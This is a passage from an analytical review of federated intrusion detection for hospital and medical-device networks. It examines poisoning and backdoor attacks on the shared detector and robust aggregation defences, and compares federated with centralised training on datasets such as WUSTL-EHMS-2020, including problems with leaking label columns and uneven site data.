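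A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker trains the model to behave normally except when an event contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual combination of packet rate and duration, which makes the model label the event as normal. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites, two of them malicious. With plain averaging, the model's macro-F1 was 0.693 with the backdoor and 0.706 without it, but the backdoored model labelled essentially every attack that carried the trigger as normal.

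An intruder benefits directly from a detector that ignores their traffic, and may already control a machine that supplies its training data. Attackers can poison diagnostic models too, but a criminal who wants money from a hospital gains little when its software misses a tumour. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues point out that someone who takes over a medical-device gateway can attack the network and corrupt the model updates at the same time. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BRFID* that it is wrong to assume participants in intrusion detection are honest, because networks contain compromised machines and, sometimes, corrupt administrators. *PrivEdge* describes a similar problem in detecting electricity theft, where dishonest customers can tamper with the meter readings used for training.

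### Poisoning a central pool

A compromised hospital can also send mislabelled records to a central pool, but it can only add records, not set the model's parameters. The pool's operator can compare labels with incident reports, notice that one hospital marks as normal what the others mark as an attack, delete the bad records and retrain. A federated server receives only parameters. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), existing robust rules for combining updates use only those parameters, never the data behind them.

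Inspecting records helps only if the poisoned ones stand out. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples have been enough to plant a backdoor in healthcare AI, whatever the size of the dataset. In its hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a dataset of one million. If the number needed does not grow with the dataset, adding honest hospitals to the pool does not weaken the attack. These findings concern clinical AI, so they may not apply to security logs. An operator who stores only pseudonymised records with few fields has less information to check. An intruder who takes over the pool can relabel every hospital's records.

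### Replacing the average

Suppose five hospitals hold equal numbers of records, so each has a weight of 0.2. For the coefficient on irregular packet timing, hospitals A to D send 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.37. The table shows what the server computes for three possible values from hospital E. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

| Rule | E sends 0.39 (typical) | E sends −5 (malicious) | E sends 0.90 (honest but unusual) |
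|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.35 | −0.73 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

With plain averaging, one compromised hospital makes the shared classifier treat a sign of attack as evidence of normal activity. The median and trimmed mean barely change. However, they also exclude the honest value of 0.90, which hospital E might send because it is the only one that has seen an attack that disturbs packet timing.

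Distance-based selection compares whole updates instead of single parameters. In the best-known method, Krum, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 hospitals when f are malicious, so five hospitals can tolerate one attacker and seven can tolerate two. If the honest hospitals' updates are widely scattered, an honest but unusual hospital can look like an attacker.

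Reputation schemes follow each site over many rounds. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues measure how closely a gateway's update points in the same direction as the median update, using a similarity s between −1 and 1. Each round they set

new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.1)))

and multiply the site's weight by its trust. A site with s = 0.5 moves towards a trust of 0.99. A site with s = 0, whose updates are unrelated to the majority's, moves towards 0.23, so the scheme eventually counts an honest hospital with very unusual data at about a quarter of its proper weight. The scheme also reacts slowly. A site that earns nothing in every round still has 35% of its starting trust after ten rounds, and the malicious gateways typically took 12 to 18 rounds to fall below 0.15.

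Experiments confirm that defences against corrupted updates also reject updates from honest sites. Aljumaily and colleagues ranked sites by how much their mix of traffic differed from a reference set. With no attack under way, multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites and 40.7% from the least typical third. The same honest participants can also be rejected repeatedly. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that, in tests of a backdoor defence, five honest participants had 69.2% of their updates rejected, against 13.5% for honest participants overall. A children's hospital with unusual devices could be shut out in this way, and the other sites might mistake its repeated rejections for a sign of a break-in.

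### Detection before and after a defence

Several 2026 studies measured how far these defences restore detection. Alkazaz (2026) tested *FedSecure* on 100 simulated devices. This defence discards updates that lie outside the main cluster and gives more weight to representative ones. The table gives F1 for that study and macro-F1 for the others. Datasets and tasks differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row.

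| Study | Malicious sites | Attack | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attack | Krum or multi-Krum, attack | Study's own defence, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL-Mashakbah and colleagues | 30% | Flipped labels | 0.979 | 0.750 | 0.885 | 0.959 |
| AL-Mashakbah and colleagues | 50% | Flipped labels | 0.979 | 0.502 | 0.810 | 0.903 |
| Alkazaz | 30% | Flipped labels | 0.831 | 0.412 | 0.718 | 0.865 |
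| Aljumaily and colleagues | 20% | Reversed, enlarged updates | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | 30% | Updates tailored to the defence | 0.706 | 0.046 | 0.693 | 0.641 |

Only AL-Mashakbah and colleagues used data from medical devices. The defences recover most of the lost detection, but the attackers in the last row knew the rule. They sent updates just inside its limits for size and direction, so the servers never rejected them. The defence still helped because it capped the damage each update could do. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours multi-Krum because they did not tailor an attack to it.

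A classifier that combines decision trees from several sites can withstand a minority of compromised sites without any added defence. Muallem and colleagues pooled 100 trees from each of three simulated sites and classified events by vote. When they flipped up to 60% of one site's labels, the pooled model's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 trees from the other two sites outvoted the 100 from the compromised site. The compromised site's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33% accuracy, so a server with a shared test set could detect it. But 84.33% is surprisingly high, because a model trained on mostly wrong labels should get most events wrong. The corruption may have been milder than the description suggests, and the result comes from a single simulation.

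Hidden triggers are harder to stop. Tusar and Sazid (2026) re-examined such defences in *When Does Trust Help?*, using ten sites, up to two of them malicious in the main tests. Their own defence, RepGuard, scores each site's model against one trained on a small trusted dataset. In the next table, trigger strength is the amount added to a few input values.

| Study | Malicious sites | Triggered attacks passed, plain averaging | Triggered attacks passed, study's own defence |
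|---|---|---|---|
| AL-Mashakbah and colleagues | 30% | 91.5% | 6.8% |
| Alkazaz | 30% | 91% | 12% |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Tusar and Sazid, strength 0.5 | Up to 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Tusar and Sazid, strength 5 | Up to 20% | 95% | 97% |

The defence of Aljumaily and colleagues failed because backdoor updates were small and pointed in the expected direction. A trimmed mean did much better on the same data, passing 5.4%. Multi-Krum passed nearly everything in five of ten runs and nearly nothing in the other five, so a single run could have suggested either that it worked or that it failed.

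Tusar and Sazid also explain that earlier results may look too good because in some tests the defence had the attacker's exact trigger. When Tusar and Sazid gave their defence the trigger, the share of triggered attacks that passed fell from 49% to 12%, but a real hospital would not know the trigger. The outcome also depended on the dataset. On one of their three datasets, RepGuard-type defences cut even a strong trigger's success from nearly 100% to between 40% and 57%. With differential privacy added at ε = 0.32, a strict setting, 73% of triggered attacks still passed.

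### When the defences fail

Most defences assume that honest sites outnumber malicious ones and send broadly similar updates. Alkazaz warns that as attackers approach a majority, their updates can form the main cluster, and the server may then discard the honest ones. This can happen in single rounds even when attackers are a minority overall. The experiments randomly chose 10 of 100 devices for each round. If 30 of the 100 are malicious, attackers make up at least half of the participants in about one round in seven. A hospital group avoids this sampling risk if every member takes part in every round, but in a group of five, two compromised members already make up 40%.

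Very uneven data weaken the defences even without an attack. In Alkazaz's most uneven setting, Krum's F1 was 0.642 with no malicious devices, against 0.743 for plain averaging. With 40% malicious devices, *FedSecure* reached 0.702 and Krum 0.431. Small gaps between methods in this study are unreliable because some of its figures conflict. With 30% malicious devices in the same uneven setting, *FedSecure*'s final F1 is 0.752 in one table, but it reaches 0.80 within 98 rounds in another analysis.

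The reference used to judge updates also matters. When Aljumaily and colleagues compared each update with the previous round's average, the attackers gradually steered that average. With 20% malicious sites, macro-F1 fell to 0.012 and the servers rejected 85% of honest updates. A reference trained on a small clean dataset prevented this, but someone must supply and protect that dataset.

### A site with 40% of its labels corrupted

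Almohammadi and colleagues ran the most relevant test on data that include patient readings. They split WUSTL-EHMS-2020 among five simulated sites and corrupted 40% of one site's training labels. They weighted each site's model by a reliability score based equally on its performance on the site's own validation data and its agreement with the consensus predictions. This lowered the corrupted site's weight only to 0.17, compared with about 0.2 under equal weighting. With uneven data, the shared model's MCC was 0.675 with reliability weighting and 0.678 with ordinary weighting by size, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

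The reduction is small because of the score's formula. The sites' detectors find about half the attacks with few false alarms, so their balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal events passed) is about 0.75. A model that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If its predictions differ from the consensus by 0.2 on average, and the other models' by 0.05, it still gets a weight of about 0.16.

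The corrupted site also did almost no damage. Ordinary weighting gave an MCC of 0.676 with clean labels and 0.678 with the corrupted site. Almohammadi and colleagues call this a benign noise test, not an attack, and say that reliability weighting gave no protection in it. A real attacker could do more damage, since each site reports its own validation result and could invent a good one.

### Secrecy against inspection

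Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, which hides the individual updates that most of these defences need. In the example with five hospitals, the server would see a total of −3.64. It could detect a problem from that total, but it could not identify the hospital that sent −5 or compute a median. A subtler attack would not show up in the total.

Giving up secure aggregation also weakens privacy, because readable updates allow property inference. Aljumaily and colleagues used them to estimate each site's mix of traffic types, and the estimates correlated with the true mix at 0.81.

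As a compromise, AL-Mashakbah and colleagues base the trust check on unmasked sketches of the gateways' updates. However, each gateway computes its own sketch and multiplies its update by its trust score before masking it. They acknowledge that the server cannot verify this weighting. A malicious gateway could therefore send a poisoned update with the sketch of an honest one. Their experiments tested attackers who corrupted their training data but otherwise followed the protocol.

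*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other approaches. PEAR computes similarity scores on encrypted updates. FedGT uses group testing, in which the server sees only the totals for overlapping groups of sites. If every group that includes hospital C gives a bad result and the others do not, C is probably the source. Smaller groups make the source easier to identify but reveal more about each member.

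Aljumaily and colleagues use two servers run by separate organisations. Each site splits every number in its update into two random-looking parts, so 0.9 might become 5.3 for one server and −4.4 for the other. The servers jointly check the update's size and direction and reveal only whether it passed. In tests, estimates of a site's traffic from one server's parts were no better than chance, but combining both servers' parts recovered as much as readable updates did. The privacy therefore depends on the two organisations not colluding.

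Aljumaily and colleagues' scheme used 1.72 MiB per round for ten sites, about 19 times the upload of plain federated learning. Their model had 2,319 parameters. A model as large as AL-Mashakbah and colleagues' medical-device detector would need roughly 90 MiB, which hospital networks can carry. These figures are partly estimates, because Aljumaily and colleagues simulated ideal versions of four cryptographic components.

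Testing each new model locally before installation also works under secure aggregation, because the test needs only the finished model. It would not identify the member responsible for a bad model, and it would miss a trigger that is absent from the test records.

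## How close do distributed classifiers come to centrally trained ones?

Rahman, Tout and colleagues (2020), in *Internet of Things Intrusion Detection*, made one of the early comparisons of attack detectors for small networked devices trained centrally, on each device alone, and with federated learning. The federated detector was nearly as accurate as the centralised one and outperformed those trained on a single device. But the team used NSL-KDD, which contains no medical devices and is a cleaned-up version of a dataset that goes back to attacks staged on a simulated US Air Force network in 1998.

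The introduction to *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks* (2026) presents it as established that distributed classifiers are about as accurate as centrally trained ones. Hospitals also need to know how many attacks a detector misses, because accuracy can stay high even when it misses half of them.

### Five simulated sites, one set of test records

Almohammadi and colleagues tested centralised, federated and local-only training on the same records from a medical set-up, the WUSTL-EHMS-2020 dataset. They divided the records among five simulated sites, each of which used 70% of its share for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The centralised model trained on all five training sets together. The combined test set had about 2,450 records, 309 of them attacks. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, dividing the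 records differently each time.

In the even version, every site had the same number of records and the same share of attacks. In the uneven version, each site received a random amount of normal traffic and a random number of attacks. The training sets ranged from 83 to 8,598 records, and the share of attacks in them ranged from 0.6% to 96.3%. All the models in the table use gradient boosting, and the local-only rows give the average of the five sites' separate models.

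| Sites' data | Training | Recall | Normal events flagged | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Centralised | 0.519 | 0.0% | 0.694 | 0.901 |
| Even | Federated | 0.515 | 0.2% | 0.683 | 0.899 |
| Even | Local-only | 0.517 | 0.2% | 0.686 | 0.888 |
| Uneven | Centralised | 0.524 | 0.0% | 0.700 | 0.912 |
| Uneven | Federated | 0.533 | 0.7% | 0.673 | 0.895 |
| Uneven | Local-only | 0.625 | 14.3% | 0.540 | 0.871 |

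When the data was spread evenly across sites, the three arrangements performed almost equally well. The largest difference in MCC was 0.011, less than half the typical variation between runs. Each site had about 2,280 training records, including nearly 290 attacks, and a model trained on these alone did almost as well as the centralised model, which had five times as many. A hospital in that position would gain very little from pooling data or from federated learning.

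With uneven data, local-only training did much worse overall than federated or centralised training, despite having the highest recall in the table. The average local-only model caught about 193 of the 309 attacks but raised about 306 false alarms, so three in five of its alarms were wrong. Sites whose records were mostly attacks had probably learned to treat a lot of normal traffic as an attack. The federated model caught about 165 attacks with 15 false alarms, and the centralised model caught about 162 with hardly any.

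The federated model's MCC was 0.027 lower than the centralised model's, a gap smaller than the standard deviation between federated runs (0.045). That variation came partly from the reliability weighting, which also failed to protect against a corrupted site. With ordinary weighting by size, the standard deviation fell to 0.015 and the gap was 0.024, which is harder to attribute to chance. The size-weighted model raised hardly any false alarms but caught about 152 attacks, ten fewer than the centralised model.

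Two further results suggest that keeping the data apart does not always produce a gap this large. When Almohammadi and colleagues chose the decision threshold on the tuning data instead of fixing it at 0.5, the federated MCC rose to 0.693. They adjusted only the federated model's threshold, which slightly favours that model in the comparison. With logistic regression, a much simpler model, federated averaging reached 0.694 on the uneven data, against 0.692 for centralised training.

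### Which attacks the detectors missed

Every model in the table missed nearly half the attacks, except the local-only models on uneven data. Almohammadi and colleagues found that the federated model caught every case of data alteration but missed 87% of the spoofing cases with even data and 84% with uneven data. The spoofing laptop only reads the packets, so the traffic and patient readings look much as they normally do.

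The federated detector caught the attack that could lead to a wrong treatment and mostly missed the one that breaches confidentiality, which is better for patients than the reverse. However, these results make it hard to compare training methods, because one attack is very easy to detect and the other is almost impossible to detect.

A detector that caught all 138 alterations in the uneven test set, missed all 171 spoofing cases and raised no false alarms would have a recall of 0.447 and an MCC of 0.643. The federated model caught every alteration and about 27 spoofing cases. If the centralised model also caught every alteration, as its recall suggests, it caught about 24 spoofing cases. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on a couple of dozen spoofing records and a few false alarms.

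The type of model made little difference either. Across seven types of classifier and both ways of dividing the data, MCC ranged from 0.671 to 0.723 with centralised training and from 0.670 to 0.694 with federated training. On the even data, the federated model did as well with seven groups of inputs as with all thirty. The inputs it kept in every run were a set of connection flags and two measures of packet timing. If a few inputs hold nearly everything a model can learn, a site needs few records to learn it, and almost any sensible way of combining the sites will work. A harder dataset, with attacks of graded difficulty, might show larger differences between the methods.

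Almohammadi and colleagues suggest that detecting spoofing would require other kinds of data, such as how hardware addresses behave on the network. Devices on a local network announce which hardware address belongs to which internet address, and an attacker who wants to intercept traffic between two devices usually forges these announcements. A detector could therefore look for an internet address that is suddenly linked to a different hardware address.

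### The column that gives the answer away

The raw dataset still contains the hardware address that identifies the attacker's laptop. Almohammadi and colleagues trained centralised models with and without the suspect columns to see how much this matters.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Recall | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including the hardware address | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hardware address alone | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
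| All except the hardware address | 94.0% | 0.523 | 0.699 | 0.951 |
| Also without source port and record number | 94.1% | 0.529 | 0.702 | 0.924 |

Removing one column cut recall almost in half but lowered accuracy by only six points. The source port and the record number had a smaller effect, improving the ranking of events (AUC) but not helping the model catch more attacks at the usual threshold.

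A detector that has memorised one laptop's address is useless against an intruder who uses a different laptop or changes the address in software. Including the address column would also invalidate any comparison between training methods. A site needs only a few attack records to learn the attacker's address, so centralised, federated and local-only models could all score close to 100%, and the researchers would report that federated learning matches centralised training.

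### How to read near-perfect scores on this dataset

Scores above 98% on WUSTL-EHMS-2020 are common. *FedLC-Trans* (Gong, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier results involving the dataset or a version of it, with accuracies from 98.5% to 99.98%. Its federated detector, trained on five uneven simulated sites, reached 99.13%.

Gong and colleagues tested on 30% of the records, or about 4,900, including some 614 attacks, 337 of them spoofing. Their accuracy of 99.13% means the detector made about 43 errors. Even if every error were a missed spoofing case, it would have caught about 87% of the spoofing, while the models of Almohammadi and colleagues caught between 13% and 16%.

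The hardware address is an obvious possible explanation for a gap of that size, but there are others. Gong and colleagues used a much more complex neural network, which might have found patterns that simpler models missed. Random splitting can also help a flexible model, because the attacks came in bursts and a test record may closely resemble records in the training set. In other studies, researchers may have generated artificial attack records before separating the test data, leaving near-copies in both the training and test sets.

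To avoid that last mistake, Gong and colleagues balanced the classes, fitted the scaling and selected the inputs using only the training data. This stops information about the test records from reaching the model. It does not help if a legitimate-looking input identifies the attacker, so a reader still has to check whether the address was among the inputs.

It is also unclear how federated their result is, because they scaled the data, chose the inputs and compressed them using the whole training set before dividing it among the five sites. Real hospitals would have to pool their records to do this. Almohammadi and colleagues instead had each site rank the inputs itself and send the server only an ordered list of input names.

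The healthcare study *Big Data-Driven Federated Learning Model for Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection* (Alaskar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports a federated accuracy of 99.93% on a public dataset of cyberattacks, but one column in the data may give away the label. This "confidence score" has a correlation of −0.87 with the label, and 0.98 after the researchers grouped the scores into bins. Its name suggests that an earlier detector produced it, in which case the new model mostly learned to repeat that detector's output. A logistic regression trained at a single site also reached 99.93%, so federated learning did not improve accuracy.

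### Four datasets with the data spread evenly

In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Si-ahmed and colleagues removed the columns that mainly labelled the records. They trained neural networks on WUSTL-EHMS-2020 and three general network datasets, splitting the training data evenly across 2, 4, 8 or 12 simulated sites. The ranges in the table cover those four settings.

| Dataset | Medical data | Accuracy | Recall |
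|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | No | 98.6–99.1% | 0.982–0.990 |
| UNSW-NB15 | No | 98.8% | 0.939–0.951 |
| ToN-IoT | No | 97.9–98.1% | 0.979–0.984 |
| WUSTL-EHMS-2020 | Yes | 93.8% | 0.515–0.570 |

The accuracy above 98% given in the paper's conclusion does not apply to the one dataset with medical content. On that dataset, the federated detector with two sites caught 212 of 400 attacks (53%) and raised 15 false alarms. Attacks were about as rare in the UNSW-NB15 test set (11%), where the detector caught about 95% of them, so rarity does not explain the low recall on the medical dataset.

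These figures agree closely with the leak-free results of Almohammadi and colleagues, although the two groups used different models. Both groups reported accuracy near 94% and recall a little above one half, and both found that the timing of packets arriving at the destination was among the inputs that most influenced the model. This agreement makes it more likely that ordinary models can find about half of the attacks in WUSTL-EHMS-2020 without the give-away columns, and less likely that the 99% scores reflect better detection.

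The number of sites hardly affected accuracy. Recall on the medical data was highest with 12 sites, at 0.570, but that run used a different test set, with 419 attacks instead of 400. With samples of this size, chance can move recall by two or three percentage points, so the rise does not show that more sites help.

Si-ahmed and colleagues concluded that federated training performs comparably to centralised training on all four datasets. They stacked the two approaches' results in a single bar and treated an even split as a sign of equal performance. A recall of 0.55 stacked on one of 0.53 would look much the same, so the charts rule out a large gap but not one of a few points. They also picked the best federated settings before comparing, probably using the test records, since they describe only a training set and a test set. This would slightly inflate the federated results.

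Their experiments rest on assumptions that a real system might not meet:

- Every device has enough computing power to train the model.
- Delays between the devices and the server stay within acceptable limits.
- Connections remain stable throughout training.
- Every site has a similar mix of normal events and attacks.

The last assumption fits their own design poorly, because the sites in that design are patients' smartphones, each collecting readings from one person's medical devices. Such a phone would hold a single patient's data and, in most cases, no attacks. The experiments instead gave each site a random share of all the data.

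### Tests on CICIoMT2024

CICIoMT2024, which covers 40 medical devices and 18 kinds of attack, is much more varied than WUSTL-EHMS-2020 and has also produced higher scores. In *FedMamba-IoMT*, Al-Sharo, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) divided about 3.2 million of its records unevenly among simulated sites, and their federated detector identified the correct class (normal or one of the 18 attacks) 99.52% of the time.

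In one comparison of published scores, the centralised results range from 73.3% to 99.99% and the federated ones from 94.6% to 99.80%. The studies did different things, so the 21-point gap between the worst centralised and worst federated results doesn't show that federated learning is the safer choice. The 73.3% comes from the dataset's creators, who used a plain neural network and the full list of classes, while the 99.99% comes from a shorter list. The task alone can make a large difference. One centralised model in the comparison was right 99.58% of the time when it only had to separate attacks from normal traffic, but 77.73% when it had to name the attack.

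Al-Sharo and colleagues conclude from the literature that federated detectors are 1% to 6% less accurate than centrally trained ones. Their tables include an exception, on a dataset of industrial devices, where one group's neural network reached 96.01% accuracy with centralised training and about 98.60% with federated training. Federated training should not normally beat centralised training by that much, so the two versions probably differed in other ways.

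Misbah, Sebbar and Hafidi (2025), in *Securing Internet of Medical Things*, divided CICIoMT2024 equally among ten simulated devices and combined the devices' models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 99.22%, but a small neural network reached only 77.59%. As a rough comparison, the dataset's creators got 73.3% from a centralised neural network. The two networks and their settings differed, so the four-point lead is not evidence that federated learning helps. But these results don't suggest a large loss from keeping the data apart, and the choice of model mattered far more.

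The 99.22% accuracy needs some caution. Misbah and colleagues also report a recall of 99.22%, but recall averaged over classes in proportion to their size always equals accuracy, so it is not an independent measure of how many attacks the detector caught. The detector could miss most instances of a rare attack with little effect on the figure. In the best-performing version, another model learned to combine the devices' predictions, which the published procedure generates on the test data. If that model also learned from the test labels, the score is too high.

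Privacy protection can reduce accuracy more than federated training does. When Al-Sharo and colleagues added differential privacy at ε = 3, accuracy on CICIoMT2024 fell from 99.52% to 98.18%, nearly quadrupling the error rate. Almohammadi and colleagues measured a small gap between federated and centralised training, but they did not add noise for privacy.

### Can simulated sites stand for hospitals?

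In the medical tests described here, researchers split one dataset into pieces and treated each piece as a site. In the experiment with WUSTL-EHMS-2020, all five "hospitals" therefore have the same sensors, the same monitored patient and the same attacker's laptop. An uneven split changes how many records of each kind a site holds, but normal records still look alike across sites. Real hospitals buy monitors from different manufacturers and run different networks, so a gap between packets that is routine in one may be suspicious in another. These differences would make classification harder for a single shared model, which could then trail the centralised model by more than 0.027 in MCC. The centralised model's score would probably fall too, because its training data would contain the same differences.

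The comparison with local-only training overstates the benefit of federation in one way and understates it in another. Some simulated sites had training data that consisted almost entirely of attacks, unlike any working hospital network, so their local models were worse than a real hospital's would be. Almohammadi and colleagues also redrew the uneven division of data until every site had at least 30 attack records, which left out hospitals that have never recorded an attack. Those hospitals cannot train this kind of classifier on their own and would have the most to gain. The gap of 0.133 in MCC between federated and local-only training is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular hospital would gain by taking part.

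The published margins of error are standard deviations over five random reshuffles of the same 16,318 records. They show how much the result depends on the shuffle, but not how much it would vary between hospitals, because all the data come from one laboratory.

Some studies have made parts of the set-up more realistic. Chaudhary and Rajasegarar (2026), in *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, ran federated training on a physical testbed of small devices. It performed comparably to the centralised method and transferred much less data. This is evidence that modest hardware can run federated training, which Si-ahmed and colleagues had to assume, but it comes from a single network in one laboratory. The Gotham dataset, which Al-Sharo and colleagues also used, keeps the traffic of 78 emulated devices separate, so researchers can treat each device as a site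 and the differences between sites come from the devices rather than from a random draw.

Almohammadi and colleagues claim only that their results show feasibility in an experiment. As a stricter test, they plan to train a detector on WUSTL-EHMS-2020 and test it on CICIoMT2024 without retraining, then do the reverse, and report how far recall and MCC fall. They also plan a federation in which each dataset is a separate site. Both tests require a common set of inputs, such as packet counts, durations and gaps, which would exclude the patient readings found in only one of the datasets. Even then, the data would come from different laboratories, not working hospitals. So far, the results support only the claim that combining models loses little performance compared with pooling records when sites resemble each other.

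## What happens when hospitals' data differ?

One hospital may have recorded dozens of network scans and no ransomware, while another has recorded ransomware but no scans. A city hospital may log a hundred times as much traffic as a rural clinic. Researchers call such data uneven, or non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). Uneven data can make the shared model worse, and even a good model can end up with the wrong alarm level.

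### Why averaging suffers

During local training, each hospital's copy of the model drifts towards whatever suits its own records. If those records contain only normal traffic and flooding attacks, the copy can reduce its errors by labelling every unusual event as flooding. A copy trained where the only attacks are spoofing learns to label them all as spoofing, and averaging the two copies may produce a model that recognises neither attack.

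Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda tested an extreme case on CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on general networked devices, in *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025). They gave each of seven sites normal traffic and a single family of attacks. Federated averaging reached 28.9% accuracy and did not improve over 100 rounds. With five sites that all held the same mix, it peaked at 86.3%.

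Large sites can also influence the shared model more than their size justifies. In the earlier example, the hospital with 8,000 records takes 80 training steps per round, and the hospitals with 1,000 records take 10 each. If every step moves the parameters about equally far, the large hospital's model moves eight times as far and then gets eight times the weight in the average, so its effect on the shared model is 64 times that of a small hospital. *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks* describes a milder case. One site held mostly video traffic with many flooding attacks, and another held sensor traffic with more scanning. The video site had more data, so in early rounds the shared model was poor at detecting scans.

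Differences in attack rates can shift the scores without changing their order. Suppose two hospitals of equal size each train a logistic regression. Attacks make up half of hospital A's training records but only 1% of hospital B's. The two models give each measurement the same weight and differ only in the bias, the constant added to every score. Scores in logistic regression are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an attack, so B's bias is lower than A's by ln(99), or about 4.6. Averaging the two models gives a bias 2.3 below A's and 2.3 above B's.

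An event that A's own model would score at 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39. The averaged model gives it log-odds of 1.39 − 2.30 = −0.91, which is a score of 0.29, so it no longer triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. An event that B's own model would score at 0.20 now scores 0.71 and does trigger one. Within each hospital, the order of events and the AUC stay the same, because all the log-odds move by the same amount. To raise the same alarms as their own models do at 0.5, A would need a threshold of 0.09 and B would need 0.91.

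Pooling the records would not remove this problem. A pooled model would fit its bias to the combined attack rate of 25.5%, which would put the bias 1.1 below A's but 3.5 above B's. The model would still flag A's event, with a score of 0.58, but it would raise even more false alarms at B.

### A model that ranks events well but raises too few alarms

Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues observed such a shift with ten simulated sites in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection in IoT* (2026). Four sites held traffic from Edge-IIoTset, which covers industrial and other networked devices. Four held parts of TON_IoT, which combines device readings, network traffic and system logs. The other two held medical-device logs and patient-monitoring alerts that the researchers assembled themselves.

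The researchers grouped events into windows, summarised each window with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and trained a logistic regression to label each window normal or anomalous. They trained one model centrally and another with 20 rounds of federated averaging. They tested both on the same 22,698 windows, of which 15,420 were anomalous, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Training | AUC | Recall | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
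|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.995 | 0.993 | 101 | 484 |
| Federated | 0.995 | 0.530 | 7,246 | 14 |

The two models ranked the windows equally well, but the federated model missed nearly half the anomalies because it scored them below 0.5. Recall fell mainly at the medical sites, from 0.995 to 0.290. At the other eight sites together, it fell from 0.992 to 0.917.

A difference in bias cannot be the whole explanation. The industrial sites had a lower anomaly rate than the medical ones, so they should have seen more false alarms after averaging, but they too missed more anomalies. The ranking of inputs by importance also changed. At the medical sites, average systolic blood pressure fell from 12th to 30th, while a measure of network connection flags rose from 11th to 5th.

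### Doubts about the result

The reported collapse depends on when training stopped. In each of the first four rounds, overall recall was at least 0.991, close to the centralised level. Recall at the medical sites was 0.999 in round 12, 0.348 in round 14, 0.904 in round 16, 0.003 in round 19 and 0.290 at the end. The parameters were still changing by large amounts at that point, so the model had not settled. A team that kept the model from the round with the best results on separate validation data would have reported a very different result.

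High recall at the medical sites was not a sign of good detection either, because about 95% of the test windows there were anomalous and only about 490 were normal. Flagging every window would give a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.975, exactly the medical sites' figures in the first four rounds. The centralised model also had an F1 of 0.975 there, which, together with its recall, implies that it flagged about 430 of the 490 normal windows. Its balanced accuracy was therefore only about 0.56, lower than the federated model's 0.645.

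The overall AUC hides this weakness because only about 4% of the pairs it compares consist of two medical windows. Within the medical sites, the federated model's AUC was 0.940.

One input may also reveal the label. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues list "the proportion of anomalous events within the trace" (their term for a window) among the statistics. Each medical window contained a single event, so this proportion would equal the label there. The medical sites' AUC of 0.940 makes a complete leak unlikely, but a leak could help explain the AUC of 0.998 at the other sites. The medical labels may reflect illness as well as attacks, because they draw on patient alerts, and blood oxygen was the most influential input.

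The published site sizes are inconsistent. One site has 113 windows in the description of the data but 3,049 in the test results, although the test set should be 20% of each site's windows. This matters for explaining the results, because federated averaging weights sites by size. The medical sites hold 69% of all windows according to the data description, or 44% if the test sets are 20% of each site. Either way, it is hard to argue that larger sites simply outweighed them in the average.

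The study shows how a high AUC can coexist with missed alarms, but it is weak evidence of how much recall a hospital federation would lose. Other tests on uneven data found much smaller effects. Almohammadi and colleagues measured only a small gap in MCC between federated and centralised training. Gong and colleagues reported about 99% accuracy on three medical datasets with plain averaging, but their five sites had nearly equal numbers of records and, as noted earlier, their score on WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is hard to explain.

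### Setting the threshold at each site

The easiest remedy is for each hospital to choose its own threshold, which requires no retraining. A hospital with labelled attacks can pick the value that best balances missed attacks against false alarms. A hospital that has never recorded an attack can set the threshold so that, for example, one normal event in 10,000 raises an alarm, but it will not know how many attacks this misses.

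Robalino-Díaz and colleagues tried a related method called Platt scaling. It keeps the threshold at 0.5 and converts each model output s, here the log-odds, into a new probability:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + c)))

The values a and c come from labelled records. If a is positive, the order of events does not change, so the effect is the same as moving the threshold. Overall recall rose from 0.530 to 0.999. The results at the medical sites show the cost:

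| Model at the medical sites | Recall | Normal windows flagged, out of about 490 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.995 | about 430 | about 0.56 |
| Federated | 0.290 | at most 1 | 0.645 |
| Federated, rescaled | 0.990 | about 380 | 0.607 |

After rescaling, the model caught the anomalies it had missed mainly because it flagged most windows. An AUC of 0.940 implies some intermediate threshold would catch many anomalies with far fewer false alarms. The researchers do not say which records they used to fit the scaling. If they used the test records, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

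### Limiting drift and correcting for unequal work

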